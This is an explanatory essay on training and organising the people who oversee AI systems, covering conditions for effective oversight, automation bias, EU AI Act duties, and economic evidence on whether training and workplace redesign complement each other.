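# Training the people who oversee, audit and operate AI systems, and redesigning the organisations they work in

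## Who watches over AI systems, and what they need in order to do it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and air traffic services can all use it, and the European Union's AI Act will require it for systems it classes as high-risk. Two ways to improve oversight are to train the people who do it and to change the organisation around them, including how many cases reach them, how much time and authority they have, and what their managers reward. Training is usually easier to buy than organisational change, so it matters whether training works on its own.

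### Three jobs in one hospital

A hospital might use AI to check CT scans of the head for bleeding. The software highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability. A radiologist reviews the same images, sees that the software has marked a harmless calcification as blood, and corrects the report before the emergency doctors act on it. A clinical safety officer tracks monthly error rates and may never look at individual scans. She would notice if the software began to miss more bleeds after a change of scanner. Occasionally, an outside auditor checks whether the hospital and the vendor use the software as its approval allows, and reports the findings.

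The radiologist and the safety officer are both *overseers* because the hospital has assigned them to monitor the AI system and intervene when needed. An *auditor*, who usually comes from outside the team responsible, examines an AI system or its developer against a standard and reports the result. Some laws in the United States now require such audits. The radiologist is also an *operator*, a person who runs an AI system to do a task and must take over when it fails. If the scans stop reaching the AI server, she reads them unaided. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a radiology case much like this one and treats these jobs as roles, so one person can hold two at once.

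### What oversight is, and five conditions for it to work

A paper from a 2025 seminar in Germany, which brought together computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law indicate that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is a demanding standard for anyone who pays for training, because giving staff a certificate or putting them on a rota doesn't meet it unless the likelihood or severity of harm falls as a result.

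Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways of meeting the standard, each harder than the one before. In a handover, the human takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the human spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the human corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, well enough that the pair does better than either would separately. An overseer can fall short of synergy by interfering too much, as when a radiologist overrules a correct reading.

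They also divide oversight into at least three layers.

- **Real-time** oversight deals with single outputs as they appear. The radiologist who corrects one report works here.
- **Systemic** oversight looks for patterns over many cases. The safety officer works here, together with senior radiologists and system designers, and they can have the software retrained, restrict it to certain patients or suspend it.
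- **Compliance** oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Regulators, accreditation bodies and the hospital's own compliance officers work here, and outside audits feed into it. Their powers include ordering changes and withdrawing certification.

Some faults show up in only one layer. If the software does slightly worse on one group of patients, each radiologist may see a few odd readings and dismiss them, and the problem becomes visible only when someone adds up the cases. The layers therefore need to share information, because a radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake without reporting it protects only her own patients.

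At every layer, oversight consists of monitoring and intervening. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and gathers evidence until there is enough to act on. They give three conditions for monitoring to succeed and two for intervention.

The first requirement is that the information is available. In their hiring example, an AI system transcribes video interviews and scores each applicant's fit for the job. Poor sound quality makes the transcripts less accurate, more so for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager can tell that a bad microphone affected a score only if they also see the transcription error rate.

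Next, the overseer has to notice the cue. She can easily miss a confidence figure in the corner of a crowded screen, and a radiologist who gets forty alerts in a shift will start to skip them. Then she has to interpret the cue correctly, which means judging how likely the output is to be wrong and how much harm would follow. Her judgement depends partly on her prior beliefs and experience, and on the consequences she thinks she would face for a mistake or an unnecessary intervention.

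The fourth condition is that the overseer is able to act. Gaube and colleagues include permission, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with others who share the duty. When they filled in their own documentation template for the hiring case, they found two formally designated overseers, each of whom might leave the problem to the other. The last condition is that an intervention exists that works in the circumstances and has drawbacks people will accept. Switching the software off is fairly safe when a radiologist can read the scan herself. Air traffic controllers have fewer choices because they cannot stop aircraft in flight while they decide what to do.

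| Condition | What training can change | What only the organisation or its supplier can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information is available | Almost nothing | What the screen shows, what the logs record, how soon alerts arrive |
| The overseer notices it | Knowing where to look | Screen design, number of alerts, time per case |
| She interprets it correctly | Knowing the system's typical errors | Written standards for a bad output, feedback on how past cases turned out |
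| She is able to act | Skill at the task, and some of the willingness to disagree | Permission to override, a clear division of duties |
| The intervention works | Practice in carrying it out | Whether it exists, and what it costs in time and money |

Gaube and colleagues do not sort the conditions this way themselves, but they list training as a help under only two of the five, noticing and interpreting. A course can also raise skill, which falls under the fourth. The first and last conditions depend almost wholly on whoever designs the system and runs the department. An error gets through if any one of the five fails, so a well-trained overseer can be useless for reasons that have nothing to do with her. A hospital can also give its radiologists excellent displays and full authority and get little from either if the radiologists do not know what a typical failure looks like.

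The paper proposes this framework and applies it to four cases (hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and medical diagnosis). The framework offers a sensible list of the ways oversight can fail, but it does not measure how often each failure occurs or how much spending a given sum on one condition would improve oversight.

### Automation bias and lost practice

Even when all five conditions seem to be met, an overseer may simply agree with the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead a radiologist to report a bleed that the software flagged but that isn't there, or, when the software flags nothing, to spend less time on the scan than she would have without the software.

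The habit of accepting the software's output is hard to break because it is usually reasonable. Suppose the software is right on 98 scans in 100. A radiologist who accepts every output is then also right on 98, works faster than her colleagues, and on an ordinary day nobody can distinguish her from a careful reader. Time pressure encourages the same habit, as do productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, which Gaube and colleagues list among the things that undermine oversight. A course can warn her about the habit, but it doesn't give her more time for each scan.

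Psychologists worried about a related problem long before the current generation of AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process plants with some examples from the flight deck, is the classic statement of it. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operators then have two jobs that people are badly placed to do: checking that the automatic system is working, and taking over when it is not.

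Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and sets the output swinging around the target. A veteran who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner, and he gets control back when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing, and an emergency leaves him little time to develop one. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to do this.

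Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge argues in "Ironies of Automation" that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can alert the operator to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that the operator must judge whether the computer is making decisions well, when the company installed it because it makes those decisions better than the operator does.

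Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems, which need a human least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She has little faith in classroom teaching without practice, because people will not understand or remember much of it. To maintain manual skills, she first suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, with simulator sessions as the fallback. Someone has to schedule that time and accept a little lost efficiency, so even in this early account, the best training requires some change to how the work is organised.

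Her paper argues from earlier studies and contains no new measurements, and a radiologist's work differs considerably from a night shift in a control room. Scans arrive constantly, and a radiologist who reads all of them stays in practice. The argument applies with more force if the hospital lets the software clear the normal scans and sends radiologists only the doubtful ones, or if trainees learn with the software's answer already on the screen. Gaube and colleagues see the same dilemma in present-day AI. Reduced practice and missing feedback contribute to *deskilling*, the loss of a person's own ability at a task after a machine has taken over part of it, and the people who lose the skill are the ones the organisation needs as overseers.

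### What European law asks for

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, splits responsibility for oversight between two kinds of organisation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, gives the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the hospital example the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. (The Act calls both of them "operators", so the word means something different there from the person at the controls.)

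Article 14 is mainly about design. It requires that high-risk systems let people oversee them effectively, which includes interpreting the output, overriding it, stopping the system, and staying aware of automation bias. According to the German engineering association VDE, the provider builds the means of oversight into the product, and the deployer assigns the people.

Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This goes well beyond a duty to train. Competence and training mostly help overseers notice and interpret what a system is doing, while authority allows them to act. "Support" could cover most of what else they need, such as time and information, though the paragraph does not specify this. Some firms may be reading the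 requirement narrowly. According to a trade article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies the article. A single trade article is weak evidence of how common this is, but an organisational chart cannot show whether overseers have time to do the work.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all providers and deployers, whether or not their systems are high-risk. The original wording, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to *support the development* of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any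 specific level for any individual. The official reasons are that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. A company can probably now comply by offering a suitable course, without checking whether anyone can spot a bad output afterwards.

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26, but did not change the wording of those two articles. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include ranking job applicants, the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028. These products include medical devices, so the hospital's scan reader most likely falls in this second group. As of October 2026, only the literacy article applies out of the three.

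Two further provisions could reduce the hospital's duties. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from most of the rules until their design changes significantly, and the European Union applies this exemption by type and model, not to each unit. A hospital that buys a scan reader in 2029 could therefore avoid the new duties if the vendor sold the first unit in 2027 and has not altered the design since. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements for products where other EU safety law protects people equally well. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so deployers would still have to assign trained people with authority even where the matching design duty no longer applied.

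### Two claims about training

The claim that training needs organisational redesign has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that training helps more when the organisation also changes its workflows, roles or incentives. The strong version is that training helps only then. Suppose a hospital trains its radiologists on the typical errors of its AI software and changes nothing else. If only the weak version is true, they catch some additional errors straight away, and would catch more if they had longer to look at each scan. If the strong version is true, the training makes no difference to patients until the hospital makes one of those other changes too.

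The strong claim, that training alone does no good, is most plausible in extreme cases. Getting better at spotting errors helps nobody if the overseer can neither change the report nor reach anyone who can. Most workplaces give overseers some time, some authority and a partial view of the system, so training alone seems more likely to do some good there. The strong claim is also much easier to refute, since one sound study in which training alone reduced missed errors on the job would be enough, at least for that kind of work.

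Training and redesign may not make each other more effective. For example, a warning that appears whenever a scan is too blurred for the software to read might catch the same errors that a trained radiologist would have caught, in which case the training would add less. To find out, researchers need to compare the results of training alone, redesign alone, both together and neither.

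## What it means for training and redesign to be complements

Two investments are *complements* if making one raises the return on the other, and *substitutes* if making one lowers it. The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, built a model of a firm to explain why manufacturers were leaving mass production for flexible equipment, wider product ranges and new forms of organisation. They set out the underlying idea more plainly a few years later, in an essay on Japanese firms, *Complementarities and Systems* (1994). For training (T) and redesign (R), the condition is

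f(T,R) − f(R) > f(T) − f(neither)

Here f is whatever the organisation wants more of, such as the share of an AI system's errors that overseers stop before they do harm. Its value is f(neither) when the organisation changes nothing, f(T) with training alone, f(R) with redesign alone, and f(T,R) with both. The left side is what training adds in an organisation that has already redesigned the work, and the right side is what the same training adds in one that has not. Milgrom and Roberts also count training and redesign as complements when the two sides are equal. If the inequality points the other way, they are substitutes.

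Rearranging the terms gives f(T,R) − f(T) > f(R) − f(neither), so the relationship is symmetric. If training helps more after redesign, as the weak claim says, then redesign also helps more after training. The strong claim, that training helps only after redesign, is not symmetric, because redesign may well help on its own even where training does not.

### An error that someone must notice and act on

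Suppose an error by the hospital's software reaches the patient unless the radiologist notices it and acts on it. She often fails to act because overruling the software requires a second signature and the people who can sign are busy. Training raises her chance of noticing an error from 0.5 to 0.8. Redesign lets her correct the report herself, which raises her chance of acting on an error she notices from 0.4 to 0.9. Multiplying the two chances gives the share of errors she stops.

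| | Chance of noticing | Chance of acting | Share of errors stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Training only | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Redesign only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Training adds 0.12 by itself and 0.27 alongside redesign. In both cases, the radiologist notices 30 more errors in every 100 after taking the course. She acts on 12 of those 30 under the old rules and 27 under the new ones.

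Whether the strong claim holds here depends on what "helps" means. If it means stopping more errors, the claim is false, because training alone does that. If it means being worth the money, the claim can be true. Suppose the course costs as much as the hospital would pay to raise the share of errors stopped by 0.20. Training alone raises the share by only 0.12, a net loss of 0.08, while training added to redesign raises it by 0.27, a net gain of 0.07. The claim therefore holds at any price between 0.12 and 0.27. A cheaper course would be worth buying even without redesign, and a more expensive one would not be worth buying even with it.

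Redesign also costs money. If it costs the equivalent of 0.30, redesign alone makes a loss, because it adds only 0.25. Both changes together add 0.52 and cost 0.50, a small gain. A manager who tried the changes one at a time would be right to reject each on the evidence she had, but she would never reach the combination that works. Milgrom and Roberts use this possibility to explain why companies outside Japan so often failed when they copied single features of Japanese practice, while some that adopted many features at roughly the same time succeeded.

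They add that performance can drop below its starting point until all the pieces are in place, which tempts people to abandon the reform halfway. In the hospital, radiologists who have just learned to doubt the software would query more scans, and if nobody had the job of answering queries, the main result would be a backlog. The essay uses the theory to interpret Japanese experience but doesn't test the theory, so it shows that piecemeal change can fail for this reason, not how often it does.

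### An error that two people look for

Now suppose the redesign adds a second radiologist, who reads every scan after the first radiologist has read it and catches 60% of the errors the first one missed. For simplicity, assume that whoever notices an error also corrects it.

Without the second check, training raises the share of errors stopped from 0.50 to 0.80, a gain of 0.30. With the second check, an untrained first reader misses 50 errors in 100 and her colleague catches 30 of them, so together they stop 80. A trained first reader misses 20 and her colleague catches 12 of them, so together they stop 92. The two investments are substitutes because the second check reduces the gain from training to 0.12. If the course again costs the equivalent of 0.20, it is worth buying only for a department with a single reader.

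Steps in a chain tend to be complements, and repeated checks for the same error tend to be substitutes. Reliability engineers make the same distinction. NTNU, a Norwegian university, gives formulas for both kinds of system. If every part has to work, the system's chance of working is the product of the parts' chances of working. If one working part is enough, it is one minus the product of their chances of failing. *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems* calls two components reliability complements or substitutes depending on the sign of a quantity which, for two components, combines the same four terms as the inequality above.

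Both formulas assume that the parts fail independently. Armstrong's *Joint reliability-importance of components* (1995) showed that similar results hold without this assumption, but the amounts can change a lot. Two radiologists looking at the same highlighted image will tend to miss the same bleeds. If the second reader caught only 20% of the first one's misses, training would add 0.24 instead of 0.12, and the case against paying for both would be much weaker.

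Whether training and redesign are substitutes also depends on which errors each one addresses. An automatic warning about blurred scans, for example, doesn't make a course on harmless calcifications less useful. A redesign can also work on the same step of a chain as the training. Extra minutes per scan and a course both help a radiologist notice errors, so they could easily be substitutes, even though noticing errors and acting on them are complements.

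For this reason, I doubt that training and redesign are always complements or always not. But Gaube and colleagues list five conditions for oversight, and oversight fails if any one of them is missing. That is a reason to expect complementarity when the redesign fixes a condition that training can't.

Percentage changes can hide an interaction between training and redesign. In the chain example, training raises the number of errors stopped by 60% whether or not the hospital redesigns the work (from 0.20 to 0.32, or from 0.45 to 0.72), so someone who compared percentages would conclude that the two changes don't interact. They would conclude the same about the second check, where training cuts the number of missed errors by 60% in both departments. The hospital cares how many patients it protects for its money, so the absolute difference is the right measure, and anyone reading a study that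 reports only ratios has to convert them to differences first.

### Why complementarity is hard to measure

Researchers can rarely decide which organisations train and which redesign, so they observe organisations that made their own choices. They have mostly used two kinds of test. In a test of joint adoption, they check whether organisations that have one practice are more likely to have the other. In a performance test, they compare the results of organisations with neither practice, one, or both.

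Either test can give badly wrong results, because well-run organisations tend to adopt both practices and would perform better even without them. Suppose hospitals with neither practice stop 40% of errors, and that training and redesign each add 10 percentage points without affecting each other. Suppose also that only the best-run hospitals adopt both, and that their good management adds another 20 points. A researcher would find that hospitals stop 40% of errors with neither practice, 50% with either one, and 80% with both. Training would seem to add 10 points alone and 30 points after redesign, when it actually adds 10 in each case. If hospitals instead adopted both practices after a scandal, and started 20 points behind, training would look harmful in redesigned hospitals.

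Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, worked out when this happens. In their model, firms choose several practices at once, and each firm has costs and returns that the researcher cannot see. The direction of the error depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the hidden returns to each practice are correlated across firms. Athey and Stern also show that, under some plausible assumptions, several different methods produce similar errors, so agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

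Their remedy is to estimate performance and adoption together in one system of equations. This needs outside factors that push organisations towards a practice but are unrelated to the hidden returns. *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* (Klein, 2007), a blog post that summarises the paper for non-specialists, describes these factors as instruments specific to each activity. For overseers, a regional grant that pays for courses might serve as an instrument for training, and a labour agreement that fixes reading times might serve as one for redesign. Good instruments are scarce, and Klein notes that Athey and Stern's paper contains no empirical analysis.

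Tests of joint adoption are also weak because they assume organisations know what is good for them. In a passage Klein quotes, Athey and Stern acknowledge how far scholars disagree about this. Economists usually assume that firms do as well as they can within their constraints, while some organisation theorists think managers may be systematically wrong about what their own practices cost and achieve. The law can also produce joint adoption. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, many deployers will give overseers both training and authority because they have to, so joint adoption will be weak evidence of whether the two work better together.

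Organisations also adopt practices in bundles. If nearly every hospital that trains its radiologists also changes their rota, screens and targets, hardly any will have training alone, and the estimate of f(T) will depend on a few unusual hospitals. Given these obstacles, untidy evidence is unsurprising. Ennen and Richter reviewed empirical studies in leading management and economics journals and found mixed results for complementarity between individual organisational and personnel practices, but better support for gains from combining different kinds of resources. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* also stresses how hard it is to find representative evidence on redesign and computers.

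### Performance pay and delegation in Canadian firms

In one of the more careful tests, *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, Hong, Kueng and Yang (2015) asked whether firms that start paying for performance also let employees make more of the decisions. In theory, performance pay could make an owner more or less willing to delegate. Employees put more effort into their decisions when they earn a bonus for good results, which makes delegation safer. But those who make more decisions also need larger bonuses to keep up the effort, which makes delegation more expensive.

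The data come from a Statistics Canada survey that ran from 1999 to 2006 and covered about 5,500 for-profit workplaces, chosen to represent Canadian business. The survey asked who normally makes decisions about twelve matters, from planning the day's work to developing products. Hong and colleagues counted how many of these decisions were made by the owner or head office alone, by managers alone, and by other employees alone.

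A simple comparison of firms could mislead in either direction. Very skilled staff make it easier both to delegate and to pay for performance, so the two would appear together even if neither helped the other. Very able owners may be good both at running a bonus scheme and at making decisions themselves, so they may use bonuses but delegate less, which would hide a real complementarity.

Hong and colleagues got around this by using income tax. A progressive tax takes a larger share of income in a high-earning year, so a bonus motivates less and the firm has to pay more for the same effort. Canadian provinces set their own rates and brackets. The researchers measured how progressive each province's tax was by dividing (1 − the top marginal rate) by (1 − the average rate), and smoothed the result over ten years. A flat tax scores 1, and a more progressive one scores less. Firms in provinces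 with flatter taxes were more likely to use performance pay. If taxes affect who makes decisions *only* through performance pay, the differences in delegation that follow the tax differences show how performance pay affects delegation.

| Decisions made by one group alone, out of 12 | Change with performance pay, simple comparison | Change with performance pay, using tax differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
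| Owner or head office | −1.9 | −5.8 |
| Managers | +0.9 | +5.3 |
| Other employees | 0.0 | −2.0 |

So performance pay and delegation from owners to employees do appear to be complements. But that authority goes only to managers, who also gain some from the people below them. The published version of the study, *Complementarity of Performance Pay and Task Allocation* (2019), reports both findings. If something similar happened in a hospital, a bonus scheme could give the head of radiology more authority and the radiologist who reads the scans less. The study was not about AI oversight, so this is only an analogy.

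The test depends on the assumption about taxes, which no statistical procedure can fully confirm. Progressive taxes might affect delegation in other ways, for example by changing who wants to be a manager or how many hours owners work. In one of several checks, Hong and colleagues compared workplaces in the same province whose head offices were in different provinces, and so faced different taxes by their measure. The results were similar but less precise, with about 1,500 observations instead of nearly 12,000. This rules out differences in local conditions as the explanation, but not differences between the places where head offices are. Canada also has only ten provinces, so the data contain far fewer independent tax comparisons than workplaces.

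The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. Using tax differences triples the estimated effect on owners' decisions and multiplies the effect on managers' decisions by about six. Hong and colleagues suggest that able owners were hiding the effect in the simple comparison, or that the survey measured performance pay poorly. Both explanations are plausible, but the estimates would also grow like this if tax differences affected decisions by some route other than performance pay.

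Firms that adopted performance pay because of taxes were also more likely to redesign their business processes, outsource work and remove layers of management. Hong and colleagues warn that the tax method is less reliable for these outcomes. If the pattern is real, performance pay was bundled with other changes, and some of the shift in authority may have come through them rather than directly from pay.

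This test shows that firms adopt the two practices together, but not whether firms with both are more productive than the separate effects of each practice would predict. Hong and colleagues name testing this as the next step.

### The two-by-two trial

A researcher who can assign the changes at random avoids most of these problems. In a *two-by-two trial*, the researcher randomly assigns each department to one of four groups: neither change, training only, redesign only, or both. The average result in each group estimates one of the four terms of the inequality. Random assignment makes well-managed departments no more likely than others to get either change, and it ensures that some departments get training alone.

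The researcher can measure the result with *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. The researcher also needs to count how often reviewers overrule a correct output, because otherwise a course that only made radiologists suspicious of everything would look like a success.

The main difficulty is that the trial has to be large, because it estimates a difference between two differences and the random noise from all four groups adds up. In the chain example, that difference is 0.27 − 0.12 = 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 290 seeded errors in each group. Fewer than 50 per group would be enough to show that training helps on average across departments with and without redesign. Both figures assume that errors are independent. A real trial would need more errors,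 because those read by the same radiologist are not independent.

Redesign makes this worse because it usually changes a whole department. A hospital can't easily let one radiologist overrule the software on her own while her colleague still needs a second signature. Training also spreads between colleagues, since people talk about what they learned. The researcher therefore has to randomise departments or hospitals, and twenty hospitals give only five for each of the four groups. If performance dips while people adjust, as Milgrom and Roberts suggest it can, a trial of a few weeks might also measure only the dip.

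Even a good trial compares one course and one redesign with one alternative each. If training, workflow, roles and incentives can each be either changed or left alone, there are already sixteen combinations, and few hospital systems could test them all. Milgrom and Roberts themselves warn that reducing each choice to two options can leave out an alternative that would overturn the conclusion.

A researcher could refute the strong claim with only two of the four groups, training alone and no change. If training alone showed no benefit, that would not confirm the claim, because the course might not help in a redesigned organisation either. To find out, the researcher would also need the other two groups, redesign with the course and redesign without it.

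## What firms and police forces gained from new technology, with and without reorganisation

Much of the evidence on complementarity comes from steel mills, large companies and police departments that chose whether to reorganise, so the changes were not randomly assigned. Most of these studies vary technology or whole sets of management practices, not training. They measure output, such as the hours a production line runs or the share of crimes that lead to an arrest, not how often people catch a machine's errors. Their data end in 2003, so none of them involves current AI. But they follow real organisations for years, and some come close to comparing technology or training alone with either one combined with a redesign.

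### Steel finishing lines

Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997), in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, studied 36 steel finishing lines owned by 17 companies. These lines unroll coils of sheet steel, treat the steel as a continuous strip and wind it up again. Because the lines make the same product on similar machines, it is easier to tell whether differences in output come from how people run them.

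*Old Dogs and New Tricks* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1995) uses 2,190 monthly observations from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, about five years for the average line. It measures output by uptime, the share of scheduled hours in which the line runs, which averages 92%. Ichniowski and Shaw visited the plants and interviewed managers, operators and union representatives about pay, hiring, teams, job security, job rotation, training and communication. The lines fell into four groups.

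| How managers run the line | Share of lines, January 1992 | Extra uptime, comparing different lines | Extra uptime, comparing a line with its own past |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional: none of the new practices | 17% | – | – |
| Communication: meetings or shared information, and teams with few members | 42% | +2.4 points | +2.5 points |
| Teamwork: many operators in teams and usually regular training, with some other practices | 31% | +3.6 points | +3.5 points |
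| Full set: all the new practices | 11% | +6.2 points | No line made this change |

The gains are relative to the traditional lines, after adjusting for differences such as the age of the equipment and the quality of the incoming steel. A gain of 6.2 points roughly halves the time a traditional line stands idle. Ichniowski and Shaw estimate that this gain is worth about $173,000 a month for one line, after subtracting the direct costs of the new practices.

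Comparing a line with its own past is more convincing than comparing different lines, because the people and machines stay the same. But the comparison over time covers only the two intermediate groups. The largest estimate, for the full set of practices, depends on comparing different lines, and managers who adopt every new practice may also be better in other ways.

Ichniowski and colleagues report in their 1995 working paper on the same research that adopting single practices in isolation had no effect on productivity, which gives some support to the strong claim that training helps only alongside redesign. But there is little evidence that their finding holds for training. In January 1992, 14 of the 36 lines gave regular skills training, and all 14 also had high participation in teams. The other 22 lines had neither, so it is impossible to tell from that month's data what either practice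 does without the other.

Uptime is about one point higher in the teamwork group than in the communication group, and that difference includes the effects of training, wider participation and anything else that differed between the groups. The estimates changed somewhat between versions of the research. Shaw (2004), in *The Human Resources Revolution*, gives the published gains as 1.4, 3.2 and 6.7% for the same three groups. The ranking is the same, but the communication group gains less.

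Shaw also explains how training and reorganisation might work together. On a traditional line, an operator who sees a surface defect in the steel calls the supervisor or lets the line run. On a reorganised line, he has been trained in more ways to fix the problem, knows from daily information whether the customer would reject the steel, and knows which colleagues to ask. This is close to an overseer's job, and Ichniowski and Shaw attribute the extra uptime partly to operators monitoring the line better and suggesting improvements to it.

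Shaw expresses the value of those colleagues as a sum:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ × Hⱼ

Here Hⱼ is what colleague j knows, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if worker i communicates with that colleague and 0 if not. Training raises Hⱼ, and reorganisation changes some cᵢⱼ from 0 to 1. If a course adds one unit of knowledge to every colleague, an operator who talks to two of them gains access to two more units, and one who talks to six gains six. So training and reorganisation are complements here, but only because the formula multiplies Hⱼ by cᵢⱼ.

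A survey of steelworkers offers partial support. Shaw reports that operators on lines with the new practices communicated with most of their fellow line workers, while operators on traditional lines communicated with far fewer. She acknowledges that the survey can't establish whether whole sets of practices raise communication more than single practices do.

In her other example, which covers 34 rolling lines in smaller steel mills, managers introduced problem-solving teams only where they already paid for performance, and the teams raised the return on that pay.

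### Why most steel lines kept their old practices

Only about one line in nine had adopted the full set of practices, which is odd if it is worth $173,000 a month. Such similar lines should have similar amounts to gain, so Ichniowski and Shaw think the difficulty of changing explains why most had not adopted it. Managers had to find out about the new practices, and then persuade people who had worked under the old ones for years. A supervisor used to giving instructions would have to learn to get a group to work together. Operators would have to learn new ways of working, while perhaps suspecting that they would lose their jobs in the reorganisation.

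The youngest plants were much more likely to have the new practices. Older lines adopted them under conditions such as a threat to close the plant, often together with the arrival of new managers who believed in the approach.

This makes even the before-and-after results less certain. Operators who fear for their plant may work harder whatever the managers change, and new managers may make improvements that aren't on any list of practices. Ichniowski and Shaw say that their visits revealed no other changes that could account for the gains. But the threat of closure is an obvious possible cause, and the estimates in the table don't adjust for it.

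The steel lines also suggest why training and redesign so often occur together. A manager who redesigns the work usually has to pay for training too, because the new way of working requires new skills. But a manager can pay for training without redesigning the work. Researchers should therefore find it easier to observe training alone than redesign alone, although they could observe neither in this sample.

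### Computers and skills in large American companies

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) looked at whether companies get more from computers when they also reorganise work and employ more skilled people. According to Shaw's summary, their sample was about 400 large US corporations, a little over half in manufacturing, mining or construction and the rest in services. They combined data on each company's computers from 1987 to 1994 with a survey from 1995 and 1996 that covered teamwork, how much authority individuals had over decisions, and the skills of the workforce.

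Bresnahan and colleagues tested whether firms adopt computers, reorganised work, and new products and services together, and whether firms that combine them perform better. They report complementarities among the three in both tests. In their 1999 working paper, they add that computers and reorganised work each complement worker skill. Managers in the survey also believed that computers increased workers' autonomy and the skill they needed.

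This supports the weak claim only indirectly. The study counts the education people bring with them as skill, so it doesn't show that a course for existing staff would have the same effect as hiring graduates. It is mainly about the demand for skilled labour and, according to *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, addresses productivity only "more peripherally".

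Another weakness is that the researchers could follow a company's computers over several years but observed its organisation only once, after the computer data ended. They couldn't see whether a company's computers became more useful after it reorganised, so good management remains a possible explanation.

### Police computers without new management

The share of American police agencies in a national survey that used any computers rose from less than a fifth in 1987 to more than nine in ten by 2003. Garicano and Heaton used this change to study how computers affected police work in *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector* (2007). They published the research in a journal in 2010 with the same main conclusions, but the figures here come from the 2007 version.

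Each round of the survey covered about 3,000 agencies, usually at three-year intervals, and about 8,600 agencies appear at least once. For each agency, Garicano and Heaton counted how many of nine tasks it did with computers, such as dispatching officers or storing arrest records. The average rose from 11% of the tasks to 64% over the period. They combined these counts with FBI figures on crimes and arrests. Their main measure of performance was the clearance rate, the number of crimes for which police made an arrest divided by the number of crimes reported. It averaged about 23%.

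When Garicano and Heaton compared each police agency with its own past, using computers for all nine tasks rather than none was associated with a property clearance rate 0.3 points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference was 2.0 points in a simpler comparison that allowed for factors such as agency size and local income, but not for other lasting differences between agencies. The larger figure apparently arose because better departments had bought more computers.

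For all crimes together, the estimate was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The typical agency computerised only about half of the nine tasks over the period, so it is unlikely to have gained much more than half a point.

Comparing an agency with its own past removes the differences that stay constant, such as geography. Garicano and Heaton also checked several differences that might not:

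- Troubled departments might computerise as part of an overhaul. Agencies that faced many lawsuits in 1987 did not adopt computers at a different rate from those that faced none.
- Growing cities might both buy computers and change how they police. The clearance results were no better in cities whose populations shrank or barely changed.
- Richer departments might buy computers along with other improvements. Allowing for spending on equipment did not reveal a gain either.

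Garicano and Heaton also tried two instruments, or outside factors that might push a department towards computers: how many workers in the state used one, and whether the department issued body armour. These gave no clear result for crime as a whole, but implied that full computerisation would raise the clearance rate for property crime by 23 points, more than doubling it. An estimate that large is hard to believe, and Garicano and Heaton describe the instruments as "of somewhat limited quality".

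Garicano and Heaton found that police computer use had an effect on crime close to zero once they allowed for changes in record-keeping. Recorded property crime rose by about 5% with the average increase in computer use, but much of that rise seems to come from better record-keeping. When agencies began to keep records on computers, recorded offences went up by about 10%, but homicides and car thefts, which people nearly always report, showed no clear change.

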